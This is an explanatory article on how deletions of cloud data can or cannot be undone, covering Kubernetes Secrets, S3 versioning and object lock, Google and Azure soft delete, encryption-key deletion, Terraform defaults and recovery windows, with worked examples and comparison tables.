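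When someone deletes the installation, the operator by default keeps the claims, the unseal key and the root token (an administrator's credential), according to dc-tec's *Decommission a cluster*. Kubernetes would normally delete the Secrets because they belong to the installation. dc-tec's *Deletion Policy* explains that the operator prevents this by removing the ownership links.

This protection applies when someone deletes the OpenBao installation, which is one object inside the namespace. Deleting the whole namespace also deletes the claims and the unseal key. Setting the volumes to Retain preserves the encrypted disk but not the key. A backup of etcd would contain the Secret that holds the unseal key. An administrator could restore that backup on a separate machine and copy the key out, without rolling back the whole cluster.

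GitLab, a platform for developing software, also uses OpenBao and can keep its unseal key in a Kubernetes Secret. It gives administrators a "recovery key" as well, but GitLab's *Recovery key management* states that this key cannot decrypt the stored data, and tells administrators to back up the unseal mechanism separately. GitLab can also use an external key management service, which keeps the unseal key outside the namespace, although someone could still destroy it there.

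bnerd's program has a similar limit. Its setting for deleting the managed database is off by default, but if the Nextcloud installation has its own namespace, as it normally does, the database goes anyway when the program deletes that namespace. To preserve the data, bnerd provides a Retain option that keeps the namespace, the database and the claims, although it still deletes the running application and the Secrets that bnerd's program manages.

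### A worked example

Suppose an online shop runs in a namespace called "shop". It has a web service, a database of orders on a dynamically created volume, and a Secret with the key that encrypts customers' addresses in the database. The team keeps the manifests for the web service and database in Git, but not the key, because it doesn't want everyone who can read the code to have it. Kubernetes took a volume snapshot at midnight. At noon, someone deletes the namespace. The table assumes that the shop has no other backups and that its cloud provider doesn't keep deleted disks.

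| Policy for the volume | Policy for the snapshot | Disk | Midnight snapshot | Orders the shop can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Delete | Gone | Gone | None |
| Delete | Retain | Gone | Remains | Up to midnight |
| Retain | Delete | Remains | Gone | Up to noon |
| Retain | Retain | Remains | Remains | Up to noon |

An administrator can restore the web service from Git in all four cases. If the disk survived, the administrator should recreate the namespace and connect the old volume to a new claim before applying the other manifests. Otherwise the database will start on an empty disk, and the staff may conclude that the orders are lost. If only the snapshot survived, the administrator has to register it with Kubernetes again and create a new volume from it.

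Deleting the namespace deletes the Secret under every combination of policies. Unless someone kept a copy of the key elsewhere, the shop can recover a list of what its customers ordered but can't read the addresses.

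## When can a deleted storage object or bucket be restored?

A bucket's settings at the time of deletion mainly determine whether a deleted file can be restored. Amazon S3 can keep every earlier version of a file, but only after someone turns on versioning. Google Cloud keeps deleted files for a limited time by default, while Azure does so for only some new accounts. Many companies also store database and cluster backups in buckets, so a mistaken deletion can remove the backup they were relying on.

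### Objects and overwriting

Object storage holds whole files, called objects, each under its own name in a bucket. The names often contain slashes, as in `photos/2026/cat.jpg`, which makes the bucket look as if it has folders. Recursively deleting the "folder" `photos/2026/` deletes every object whose name starts with `photos/2026/`.

In an S3 bucket without versioning, deletion is final as soon as the request succeeds. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*, S3 generally has no way to recover a deleted version. A program can also delete many objects quickly, because each request can delete up to 1,000, according to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*.

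Overwriting an object can destroy data as thoroughly as deleting it. To change one line of a file, a program normally uploads the whole file again under the same name, and in an unversioned bucket the new file replaces the old one. An overwrite is harder to notice than a deletion because the name is still in the bucket's list of objects. It also requires only permission to upload, so a coding agent that is forbidden to delete backups but allowed to upload them can still destroy last night's backup by uploading an empty file with the same name.

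### Delete markers and versions in Amazon S3

With versioning on, S3 gives each upload its own version ID and keeps the earlier versions when someone overwrites the object. Each version is a complete copy, so three versions of a 100-gigabyte backup take up 300 gigabytes, and AWS charges for all of it.

If a delete request in a versioned bucket gives only the object's name, S3 adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the current version. Requests for the object then return a "404 Not Found" error, but removing the marker restores the object. If the delete request also gives a version ID, S3 permanently deletes that version, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*.

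Restoring an object therefore means deleting its marker. AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted* warns users to check that they have selected the marker, because they can't retrieve a version they delete by mistake. In the web console, users have to type "permanently delete" whether they are deleting a marker or a version. The console can't restore a whole folder, so after a large deletion somebody has to remove the markers with a script or from the command line.

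According to AWS, removing a delete marker requires the `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` permission, which also allows the caller to destroy versions. A plain delete needs only `s3:DeleteObject`. A coding agent with only `s3:DeleteObject` can hide the objects in a versioned bucket but can't destroy or restore them.

The owner can add MFA delete, which requires a code from a second device before S3 deletes a version. Plain deletes still work without the code. S3 added conditional deletes in September 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025), a caller can include an object's ETag, an identifier that changes with its contents, in a delete request, and S3 refuses the request if the object no longer matches. A bucket policy can require this check. The check can stop a program from deleting a file that another program has just replaced,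 but it can't stop a program that has chosen the wrong file, because the program can look up that file's ETag too.

Versioning is off by default, and AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains that a bucket can never return to being unversioned once versioning is enabled. The owner, or anyone with the right permission, can still suspend it. Suspension leaves existing versions in place, but new uploads get the version ID "null", and AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* states that a delete request that doesn't specify a version ID removes the null version. For example, if a team enables versioning in January, suspends it in March and deletes two photos this way in April, it can recover a photo uploaded in February but not one uploaded after the suspension.

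### Lifecycle rules and replication

Because old versions cost money, many teams set lifecycle rules that delete them automatically. AWS recommends such rules, partly because too many versions can slow a bucket down, and gives the example of deleting old versions after 30 days. The rule then limits how long a deleted object can be restored. Under a 30-day rule, if someone deletes a photo by mistake on 1 June, S3 permanently removes it in early July, even though versioning is still on.

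Lifecycle rules can also expire current objects. In a versioned bucket, expiration adds a delete marker, but in an unversioned bucket it deletes the object permanently. A rule can select objects by the beginning of their names, so a rule meant for `logs` also covers `logs-to-keep`.

Anyone who can change a bucket's lifecycle rules can empty it without sending a delete request. AWS publishes an automated procedure that does this by suspending versioning, blocking new uploads and setting lifecycle rules that permanently delete every version. Removing a user's permission to delete objects is therefore not enough to prevent deletion, and AWS advises also denying permission to change lifecycle rules. The rules may take days to empty a bucket, so a team that notices the change quickly may still save some of its data.

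Replication copies new objects to another bucket, and AWS suggests it as a way to have a second copy after an unintended deletion. A team can choose whether S3 also replicates delete markers, which determines whether the second bucket still shows a deleted object. S3 does not replicate a deletion that names a version, so the second bucket keeps its copy of that version. S3 does replicate overwrites, since they are new uploads, so a damaged file will soon appear in both buckets.

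Replication can also fail, for example because of a wrong permission. A lifecycle rule could then delete an object that S3 had never copied. The newsletter Last Week in AWS (2026) reports that lifecycle rules no longer delete objects that failed to replicate.

### Deleting a bucket that still has objects in it

S3 deletes a bucket only if it contains no objects, old versions or delete markers. A single mistaken request therefore can't delete a non-empty bucket, but several common tools empty the bucket before deleting it.

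Whether deleting or emptying a bucket also deletes every object version depends on the tool. On the AWS command line, `aws s3 rb --force` deletes the objects in an unversioned bucket and then the bucket. AWS's *rb* explains that the command fails on a versioned bucket because it doesn't delete the versions. The "Empty" button in the web console deletes every version, and AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* warns that this can't be undone and that objects uploaded while it is running may also be deleted. In AWS's tools for PowerShell, a Microsoft command language, AWS says the `-DeleteBucketContent` switch deletes objects and versions before deleting the bucket.

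Engineers also write short scripts to empty and delete buckets. One in *Platform Tips and Tricks*, from the handbook of the US government sign-in service Login.gov, deletes all the object versions in a bucket and then tries to delete the bucket. It doesn't remove delete markers, so deleting the bucket will fail if it contains any. By then the script has deleted the data.

Terraform normally can't delete a bucket that contains any data, as someone explained in the HashiCorp forum thread *How to prevent an s3 bucket from being destroy on apply*. But if the `force_destroy` option in the bucket's configuration is on, Terraform deletes every object version in the bucket and then the bucket itself. The option is off by default and, like the snapshot settings for a database, takes effect only after an apply has recorded it.

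Teams often turn on `force_destroy` for test buckets, which they create and destroy many times a day. If somebody copies that configuration to production, one `terraform destroy` will delete the production files and their earlier versions. Emptying a large bucket takes many requests, so stopping the command partway can save some of the objects.

Terraform offers the same option for Google Cloud buckets, but it usually does less damage there because Google's soft delete keeps the deleted bucket and its objects for a time, unless someone has turned that feature off.

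### What new buckets protect by default

Azure calls objects "blobs" and buckets "containers", and each container belongs to a storage account. The table compares the three providers' default protections.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Neither versioning nor soft delete | Soft delete for objects and buckets | Soft delete for blobs and containers, if someone created the account in the web portal |
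| An overwritten object | Lost | Restorable | Restorable if blob soft delete is on |
| A deleted bucket or container | Lost | Restorable with its objects | Restorable with its blobs if container soft delete is on |
| Who can switch protection off | Anyone allowed to change the bucket's versioning | Anyone allowed to change the bucket's soft delete policy | Anyone allowed to change the storage account's data protection settings |

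Google Cloud turned soft delete on for all new and existing buckets in March 2024, because customers ranked accidental and malicious deletion among their main worries about data. The default period is a week, and nobody can purge a deleted object or bucket before its period ends. A caller can turn soft delete off by setting the period to zero, but according to Google Cloud this affects only later deletions. The owner can therefore still restore the data if an intruder deletes everything and then turns soft delete off. If the intruder turns it off first and waits about 30 seconds for the change to take effect, the deletions are permanent. A company can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy that fixes the setting for all its buckets.

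Soft-deleted objects cost as much to store as live ones, so some companies turn soft delete off. Instaclustr, a NetApp service that runs databases for other companies, announced that it would disable the feature on all Google Cloud buckets created for its platform, saying it was unnecessary there and cost customers extra.

Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* explains that the web console can restore a soft-deleted bucket and its objects together, while the command line restores an empty bucket and needs a second operation for the objects. An engineer who doesn't know this may see the empty bucket and conclude that the files are lost. The restore fails if anyone, even another customer, has since created a bucket with the same name. Soft delete gives no protection if someone deletes the entire project.

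Azure turns on blob soft delete by default for storage accounts created in the web portal, but Microsoft states that it is off for those created with PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool. The software company Cloudaware lists the same defaults for container soft delete. A coding agent usually works from the command line, so the accounts it creates will lack both protections unless it turns them on.

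Azure has separate soft-delete settings for containers and blobs. Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers* explains that container soft delete restores only whole containers, so it can't restore a single blob deleted from a container that still exists. Blob soft delete can. Neither setting protects against deletion of the whole storage account. An administrator can sometimes recover a deleted account through the portal, but Microsoft calls this a "best-effort attempt" and recommends locking the account beforehand. The lock doesn't protect the containers and blobs inside the account.

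### Object lock

S3 Object Lock prevents anyone from deleting an object version until a set date. It works only in a versioned bucket, because it protects individual versions. Someone can still upload a new version of a locked object or send a delete request that doesn't specify a version. S3 responds to that delete request by adding a marker that hides the object, but the locked version is still there. A request to delete the locked version by its ID fails with an "Access Denied" error. Lifecycle rules can't delete it either.

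In governance mode, one of the lock's two modes, a user with the permission `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can delete a locked version early, according to AWS. The user also has to request the bypass explicitly, so an ordinary clean-up script will fail even if an administrator runs it. Administrators with full access to S3 have the bypass permission, and so does a coding agent that uses their credentials. Terraform's `force_destroy` requests the bypass when it deletes locked objects, so governance mode may not stop a mistaken destroy.

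In compliance mode, not even the root user, who has full control of the AWS account, can delete the version or shorten its lock. The only way to delete it before the lock expires is to close the account. Compliance mode is therefore the stronger protection for backups, but it also makes mistakes expensive. If someone locks a huge test file for ten years instead of ten days, the company has to pay to store it for ten years.

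S3 also has legal holds, which protect an object version until someone with permission removes them. Azure has legal holds and time-based retention policies, and an administrator can remove a time-based policy only until someone locks it. According to Microsoft, a legal hold or locked policy on a container also prevents anyone from deleting the storage account that holds it. Google Cloud has retention locks too. If someone deletes an object after its lock ends, soft delete still keeps it for a further period.

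### The same mistake in four buckets

Imagine a museum's 10,000 scanned photographs in four buckets with different settings. On Monday, a faulty program overwrites 100 of them with blank images. On Tuesday, an engineer trying to empty a test bucket types the wrong name and runs a recursive delete, such as `aws s3 rm --recursive`, on the photographs. The settings were in place before the museum uploaded anything, and there are no lifecycle rules or other copies. The last column assumes that someone then tries to delete every old version.

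| Bucket | Originals left after the recursive delete | Originals left after an attempt to delete every version |
|---|---|---|
| S3, unversioned | None | None |
| S3, versioned | All 10,000 | None |
| Google Cloud, soft delete on | All 10,000, for about a week | All 10,000, for about a week |
| S3, locked in compliance mode | All 10,000 | All 10,000, at least until the lock ends |

Removing the delete markers in the versioned bucket brings back 9,900 good photographs and 100 blank ones. The engineer could recover the other 100 by deleting the blank versions, but copying each original back over its blank version is safer because a mistake would not destroy anything. If the locked bucket were in governance mode, the last answer would depend on whether the person deleting the versions had the bypass permission and used it.

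On Google Cloud, the 100 originals expire a day before the rest because their retention period began on Monday, when the program overwrote them. In the unversioned bucket, those 100 were lost before the engineer entered any command.

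## Why does destroying one encryption key make intact backups useless?

Backups of encrypted data are usually encrypted too, often with the same key as the original, so destroying that key makes every copy unreadable. S3 Object Lock doesn't prevent this, even in compliance mode, because it protects the file and not the key. The large providers normally impose a waiting period before permanently deleting a key, but a system can run normally throughout that period, so its owner may not notice the mistake in time.

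### Data keys and wrapping keys

Cloud services generally encrypt data with two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the data, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays inside a key management service, which uses it on request without releasing it. This service is called KMS on AWS, Cloud KMS on Google Cloud and Key Vault on Azure.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes how disk encryption works. When a customer creates an encrypted disk, the storage service requests a data key from KMS, which encrypts it under the customer's wrapping key. The service stores the encrypted data key alongside the disk. When the customer attaches the disk to a server, AWS uses the wrapping key to decrypt the data key. The server's hardware then holds the decrypted data key and uses it to encrypt and decrypt all data passing between the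 server and the disk.

AWS automatically encrypts snapshots of an encrypted disk, and any disks created from those snapshots. Each snapshot includes an encrypted data key, so restoring the snapshot requires the wrapping key. If a company takes a snapshot every night for a year, a single wrapping key may protect all 365 copies of its data.

Nobody can recover the data by guessing the key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. On average, an attacker would have to try half of them, which would take a billion computers, each trying a trillion keys a second, about 2 × 10^48 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Guessing the data key instead is no easier if it is also 256 bits long. Recovery would require a flaw in the encryption method or another copy of one of the keys.

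The provider's staff are unlikely to help either. AWS support could restore Grigorev's database from a copy that he couldn't see, but a hidden copy of encrypted data is useless without its key. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* states that customers can't recover a destroyed key, even though it can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days.

### Why a running server can hide the loss

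A server can keep using an attached disk after someone destroys the wrapping key, because the server's hardware already holds the data key. The server needs the wrapping key again only when it restarts or someone reattaches the disk. AWS warns that a production disk can run for months or years without any activity in KMS.

Suppose a database server has been running since January. On 1 March an engineer schedules its wrapping key for deletion in 30 days. The engineer can cancel the deletion until 31 March, when AWS deletes the key. The database continues to work. On 20 April the engineer stops the server for maintenance, and afterwards the disk won't attach. The snapshots from February are unreadable too.

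If the engineer had discovered the mistake on 19 April, they could still have saved the data. The running server could still read its disk, so they could have copied the files to a new disk encrypted under a different key. Another snapshot would not have helped, because it would have depended on the destroyed key. Restarting the server, a common first response to a technical problem, would have made the disk unreadable.

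### How a shared key limits the value of extra backups

Suppose a company has n backups. Each backup fails independently with probability q, for instance because the file is corrupt, and the company loses the key they share with probability p. The company can end up with no readable backup in two ways. It may lose the key, with probability p, and then the condition of the backups doesn't matter. Or it may keep the key, with probability 1 − p, while all n backups fail, with probability q^n. Adding the two gives:

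P(total loss) = p + (1 − p)q^n

As the company adds backups, q^n approaches zero and the total approaches p but never falls below it. The table uses illustrative values of 5% for q and 0.1% for p.

| Number of backups | Chance that all the backups fail | Chance of total loss with one shared key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.1125% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |
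| 30 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

With three backups, losing the key accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk of losing the data. Adding 27 more backups would reduce the total risk from 0.1125% to 0.1%. Halving the chance of losing the key would reduce the total risk to about 0.06%, without any extra backups.

A second key helps much more. If the company has four backups under one key, the chance of total loss is about 0.1%. If it encrypts two backups under one key and two under another, the chance is (p + (1 − p)q²)², or about 0.0012%, roughly 80 times lower. This calculation assumes the company loses the keys independently. If one Terraform configuration contains both keys, one mistaken destroy can delete both, so the second key adds little protection.

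### Scheduled deletion on AWS

AWS customers can delete only the keys that they manage themselves, so a disk encrypted under a key that AWS manages for them is safe from this mistake.

AWS deletes a customer-managed key only after a waiting period, 30 days by default, that starts when a caller schedules the deletion. KMS blocks use of the key during this period, so programs that need it fail while someone can still cancel the deletion. The customer can also set an alarm for attempts to use the key. Neither warning works for a disk that is already attached, because the server doesn't contact KMS to use it.

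After cancelling the deletion, an administrator has to re-enable the key before programs can use it. AWS records the scheduling and the final deletion in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. KMS doesn't record how many files or disks a key protects, so an engineer has to find that out elsewhere before deleting the key.

Some companies generate their own keys, import them into KMS and keep a copy in a safe. If someone deletes only the key material, the secret value inside the KMS key, the company can import it again from the copy. But if someone deletes the whole KMS key and the waiting period ends, the copy can't rescue data encrypted with a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts. AWS ties that data to the original KMS key, so a new KMS key made from the same material can't decrypt it.

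An asymmetric key is a pair, with a public key that encrypts data and a private key that decrypts it. If a company imported the pair and kept a copy, it can create a working replacement after deletion. Without a copy, it can keep losing data after the deletion. For example, a clinic's tablets might encrypt patient forms with a downloaded public key. If an administrator deletes the private key from KMS, the tablets will continue to encrypt forms that nobody can read. AWS warns that this encryption produces no error and that its alarms can't detect this use of the public key.

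A multi-Region key is a set of related keys in several AWS Regions. If someone deletes a replica, the customer can recreate it from the primary key. AWS won't delete the primary until all the replicas are gone, which makes it harder to destroy the whole set by mistake.

Customers can also connect KMS to a key manager outside AWS. This gives them more control but adds another place where someone can delete the key. According to AWS, deleting the external key makes the corresponding KMS key unusable. The waiting period in KMS doesn't apply to deletions in the external key manager, so recovery depends on that system's protections.

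### Key versions on Google Cloud and purging on Azure

A key on Google Cloud can have several versions, each with its own key material. Rotating the key creates a new version for encrypting new data. Google records which version it used alongside the encrypted data, and only that version can decrypt it. If a key has rotated every 90 days for a year, an engineer might think the oldest version is no longer needed and destroy it. The company would then lose access to every backup encrypted during the first 90 days, though its recent backups would still work.

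Google schedules a key version for destruction and lets the customer restore it during the wait. A restored version stays disabled until someone enables it. Google Cloud's *Key version states* explains that the customer sets the length of the wait when creating the key and can't change it later. So an intruder who gains access afterwards can't shorten it.

If the customer imported the key and kept the original key material, Google also lets the customer re-import it after destruction, which restores the same key version. But this may come too late for some data. Google warns that destroying a key can sometimes cause encrypted resources to be permanently deleted.

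Google's command names are easy to confuse. Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources* distinguishes "destroying" a key version, which erases its key material after the wait, from "deleting" it, which removes its entry from the customer's lists. An engineer normally has to destroy a working version before deleting it, so the data is already unreadable by the time the "delete" command works.

If someone mistakenly deletes the key for an Azure SQL database, or the vault that contains the key, the database becomes inaccessible. According to Microsoft, an administrator can recover the soft-deleted key or vault through the web portal.

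Key Vault's purge protection setting stops anyone from permanently deleting a key before the soft-delete period ends, but Microsoft leaves it off by default. Most Azure services that use keys from a vault, including Azure Storage, require it to be on. A company that uses a vault key only in its own software may never have been asked to turn it on.

Microsoft says that nobody, including its own staff, can switch off purge protection once it is on. A coding agent with full control of an Azure account could still delete the key and interrupt the service, but an administrator would have time to recover the key.

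### What Terraform does to keys

`terraform destroy` applies to any encryption keys listed in the state file, but what happens to them depends on the provider plug-in. The table shows the documented defaults.

| Terraform provider | Effect of destroying a key | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Schedules the key for deletion | Yes, until the waiting period ends |
| Google Cloud | Schedules all the key's versions for destruction | Yes, until the waiting period ends |
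| Azure | Deletes the key, then purges it | No, unless purge protection is on |

Owners may be relying on Azure's soft-delete period, during which they can recover a key they deleted by hand in the Azure portal. When Terraform deletes a key, by default it sends a second request that purges the key, which removes that protection. OpenFabr's *The Features Block*, a copy of the documentation for version 3 of the Azure provider, lists the option `purge_soft_deleted_keys_on_destroy` as true by default. The options for whole vaults, passwords and certificates have the same default.

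HashiCorp has since released version 5.0, which includes many changes that can break existing configurations. A team can explicitly set the option to false instead of relying on the default. Turning on purge protection is safer because it also applies to requests made outside Terraform.

On AWS, the `deletion_window_in_days` setting determines the waiting period, and OpenFabr's *Resource* gives its default as 30. Datadog, a monitoring company, recommends a shorter wait, such as 10 days, in a rule for its code scanner, to limit how long someone can misuse a compromised key. This is weak advice for a key that protects backups, because a 10-day wait gives the owner 20 fewer days to discover a mistake. AWS already refuses to use a key that is awaiting deletion, so a longer wait adds little risk unless the intruder can also cancel the deletion.

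Destroying the key can also make a final snapshot useless. Suppose an online shop defines its RDS database and its wrapping key in one Terraform configuration, with a name set for the final snapshot. During a destroy, Terraform deletes the database first, because its block refers to the key, and RDS takes the snapshot. Terraform then schedules the key for deletion in 30 days. The snapshot has no expiry date, but the shop cannot read it once the key is deleted. To prevent this, someone must cancel the key's deletion or copy the snapshot to another key within the 30 days.

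Running `terraform apply` again creates a new key with the same settings, but that key can't decrypt the old snapshot because the configuration doesn't contain the secret value KMS generated for the old key. To use the snapshot, the shop has to cancel the old key's deletion and reenable the key. It also has to import the key into the state file if Terraform is to manage it again.

When Terraform destroys a Google Cloud key, it removes the key from its state and destroys every version, but the empty key remains in the project. *CryptoKey* (2026), Pulumi's documentation for the equivalent resource, strongly recommends protecting such keys because destroying them makes the encrypted data irrecoverable. It also describes a `deletion_policy` setting that applies to `terraform destroy`. The default, DELETE, allows the destruction. PREVENT makes the command fail, and ABANDON removes the key from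 Terraform's state but leaves it working.

Terraform reads PREVENT from the state file. Unlike `prevent_destroy`, the setting should therefore still protect the key if someone removes the key's block from the configuration, as long as an earlier apply has recorded it in the state file.

An ordinary Terraform apply can also put keys at risk. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform import not working properly for GCP crypto keys*, a user reported that Terraform planned to destroy and recreate existing Google Cloud keys. The user traced the problem to key names that Terraform couldn't determine before the apply. The user said Terraform tried to destroy the keys' contents first, then failed to create the replacements. The plan showed a waiting period of 86,400 seconds (one day), during which an engineer who ran that apply could have restored the keys.

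### Destroying a key on purpose

Cryptographic erasure uses the same property to delete data deliberately. Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton proposed it in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996) as a way to remove a file from backup tapes without finding and rewriting every tape. The owner encrypts the file before backing it up and later destroys the key. Google Cloud calls this "crypto-shredding" and lets customers destroy keys for this purpose.

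Destroying a key is useful when a company has to delete one customer's records from many backups. The company can encrypt each customer's records under a separate key and destroy a customer's key when they leave. The other customers' records remain readable, and nobody has to edit the backups. This method also works on backups that an object lock prevents anyone from deleting.

NIST's guideline on clearing storage media, SP 800-88, accepts cryptographic erasure only if the owner encrypted the data before storing it and destroys every copy of the key. If the data was first stored unencrypted, that older copy may still be on the disk. In the cloud, some copies of the key are easy to overlook. A server with the disk attached still holds the data key, so AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* recommends detaching the disk before making the wrapping key unusable. Customers who keep their keys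 in CloudHSM, AWS's service for dedicated encryption hardware, also have to delete the hardware's backups, because AWS doesn't remove destroyed keys from them.

The waiting period also delays deliberate erasure. A company that promises to delete a customer's records within two weeks can't meet that deadline by cryptographic erasure alone if the key has a 30-day wait. The company could use keys with a short wait for data it must erase on request, and keys with a long wait for its own backups.

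### Accidents involving encryption keys

In January 2019 Microsoft deleted some customers' Azure SQL databases after its software treated a lost connection as a withdrawn key. The databases were encrypted with keys that the customers held in Key Vault. The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) quoted a message to customers in which Microsoft blamed an automated process designed to run when a customer removes a key.

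According to Microsoft's explanation, reproduced in BornCity's *Azure Active Directory outage & RCA for Azure Cloud hicups* (2019), a software update caused a worldwide failure at an outside provider of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A small number of databases then lost contact with Key Vault, so Azure treated their keys as revoked and dropped the databases.

Microsoft restored all the databases from copies made less than five minutes before the deletion. According to The Register, Microsoft asked customers to check whether they had lost important transactions from those minutes, and waived two months of charges for the restored databases and three months for the originals.

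Microsoft could restore readable data because the keys survived. If the customers had actually destroyed their keys, the same copies would have been useless. The incident also shows that losing access to a key can trigger deletion of the data itself. Microsoft warned customers in its instructions at the time that it would drop a database within 24 hours if a firewall cut off its access to the vault.

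A database can also depend on a key that its owner thinks is no longer in use. Linke (2021), in *Azure SQL Database unavailable after switching from BYOK CMK*, describes a customer who switched a database from the customer's own key to one managed by Microsoft. The switch went smoothly, but the database became unavailable much later, when the customer removed access to the old key. If the customer had purged the key instead, it might have been impossible to restore access.

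As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI agent causing permanent data loss by destroying an encryption key. This is limited reassurance, because a team that cancels a key's deletion during the waiting period has little reason to publish the mistake, and an agent can make it with an ordinary `terraform destroy` if the state file lists a key.

### Disabling a key and checking its last use

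AWS and Google recommend disabling a key before deleting it. Programs that need the key then fail, as they would after deletion, but the owner can re-enable it at any time, so there is no deadline for discovering that the key is still needed. Google suggests keeping the key disabled through at least one full cycle of the work that might need it. A company that produces a quarterly report, for example, would wait until the next report has run successfully before deleting the key.

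Backups are difficult to test this way because a company may not read them for years. If the nightly backup job switches to a new key, the old key is no longer used, but last year's copies still need it to be read. Disabling the old key causes no errors until somebody tries to restore one of those copies. AWS advises checking that no disks or snapshots depend on a key, no matter how long ago KMS last used it.

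Cost can encourage people to skip the disabled stage. When AWS introduced key deletion, it also announced that it would charge $1 a month for each disabled key from April 2016, and noted that customers could avoid this by deleting the keys. That is a small price for keeping a year of backups readable, but a company with thousands of old keys may find the saving attractive.

In April 2026, AWS began showing when each KMS key was last used, including on the screen where engineers schedule a key's deletion (AWS, 2026). Engineers previously had to search the CloudTrail logs, which is difficult for activity more than 90 days old. AWS began recording last-use dates on 23 April 2026 in most Regions, so a key with no recorded use may have encrypted important backups before then.

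A key's policy, which sets who may do what with the key, can now also consider when the key was last used. AWS gives an example policy that blocks anyone from disabling a key or scheduling its deletion if KMS used it within the past 365 days. This would stop a coding agent from deleting a key that an application used yesterday, even if the agent otherwise had permission. But an agent that can edit the policy could remove the rule first.

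The rule can also fail to protect a disk that has long been in use. If a server attached its disk on 1 May 2026 and ran without interruption, KMS might show no activity for the key since that day. By June 2027 the rule would allow someone to delete the key, even though the server would need it at the next restart. AWS warns customers not to rely on last-use information alone when deciding whether to delete a key.

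A simpler protection is to deny most users and agents permission to schedule key deletions, since few everyday tasks require it. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* explains that a policy can enforce a minimum waiting period for administrators who keep that permission. Google Cloud customers can set a similar minimum for new keys and require administrators to disable a key version before scheduling its destruction.

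### Keeping a copy under another key

These measures reduce the chance of losing a key, but the backups still depend on it. To avoid this, the owner can copy a backup and encrypt the copy under a different key. AWS lets customers choose a new key when they copy a disk snapshot. The owner must do this while the old key still works, because AWS needs it to decrypt the original data key before it can protect the copy under the new key.

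When a company creates a new key for future backups, its existing backups remain encrypted with the old key. It can safely delete the old key only after making copies of those backups encrypted with another key or deciding that it no longer needs them.

Anyone or anything that might destroy the first key should also be unable to destroy the second. If both keys belong to the same Terraform configuration, or one coding agent can delete both, the copy isn't independent. A separate account with separate administrators gives better protection. The owner should then restore the copy on a newly started server, with the first key disabled, to confirm that the copy doesn't depend on that key.

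## How long can each kind of deletion be undone?

Some deletions can't be undone at all, while others can be undone for a year or more, depending on the service and its settings. AWS Payment Cryptography, which holds the keys that protect card PINs and payments, lets customers delay a key's final deletion by up to half a year, according to AWS's *Deleting keys*. Under the default settings, a disk deleted from the same AWS account is permanently lost immediately.

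The table compares the main services, based on the providers' documentation and answers from their support forums. "The caller" is the person, script or coding agent that sends the delete request.

| Service | Default window | Permitted range | Who can restore | Can the caller shorten or skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS (keys) | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Anyone allowed to cancel key deletions | Can shorten it to 7 days, but not skip it |
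| AWS Payment Cryptography (keys) | 7 days | 3 to 180 days | Anyone allowed to restore keys | Can shorten it to 3 days, but not skip it |
| AWS Secrets Manager (passwords and tokens) | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Anyone allowed to restore secrets | Can skip it |
| Amazon RDS (databases) | None | 1 to 35 days, if the caller keeps the automated backups | Anyone allowed to restore backups; otherwise perhaps AWS support, for up to six days | Can choose to keep no new backup |
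| Amazon EBS (disks) | None | 1 to 7 days, with a Recycle Bin rule | Anyone allowed to restore from the bin | Not once the disk is in the bin |
| Amazon DynamoDB (tables) | None | 35 days, with point-in-time recovery on | Anyone allowed to restore backups | Can turn the feature off before deleting |
| Amazon S3 (files) | None | No fixed limit, with versioning on | Anyone allowed to delete versions | Can skip it by naming the version |
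| Google Cloud projects | 30 days | Fixed | Project owners | No documented way |
| Google Cloud Storage (files and buckets) | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or 0 to turn it off | Anyone allowed to restore them | Only by changing the setting before deleting |
| Google Cloud SQL (databases) | 30 days in the web console, none from the command line | 1 to 365 days for a standard final backup | Anyone allowed to restore backups; otherwise perhaps Google support, if asked within 4 days | Can decline the final backup, unless the owner has made it a setting |
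| Google Cloud KMS (keys) | 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days, chosen when creating the key | Key administrators | No |
| Azure Key Vault (keys and passwords) | 90 days | 7 to 90 days, chosen when creating the vault | Anyone allowed to recover them | Can skip it with purge permission, unless purge protection is on |
| Azure Blob Storage (files) | On for accounts created in the web portal (7 days for containers), otherwise none | 1 to 365 days for blobs | Anyone allowed to restore them | Can turn it off before deleting |
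| Azure SQL Database | Usually 7 days | 1 to 35 days | Anyone allowed to restore databases | Can usually skip it by deleting the whole server |
| Azure resource groups | None | None | Nobody | There is no window to skip |
| Railway (disks and projects) | 48 hours | Fixed | The customer, through the dashboard or an emailed link | No documented way |

Permission to restore is often separate from permission to delete. To restore a Google Cloud project, a person needs one permission for the restore and up to three more to list the projects awaiting deletion, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*. Microsoft also requires special permissions to list deleted key vaults. An engineer might therefore delete a vault, be unable to find it, and lose hours looking for a colleague who can.

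### Windows that someone has to turn on

AWS had no recovery window for deleted disks until November 2025. Its Recycle Bin held only snapshots and machine images, so a customer who deleted a disk could restore the last snapshot but lost everything written since. According to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), the bin can now also hold deleted disks, with their contents at the time of deletion.

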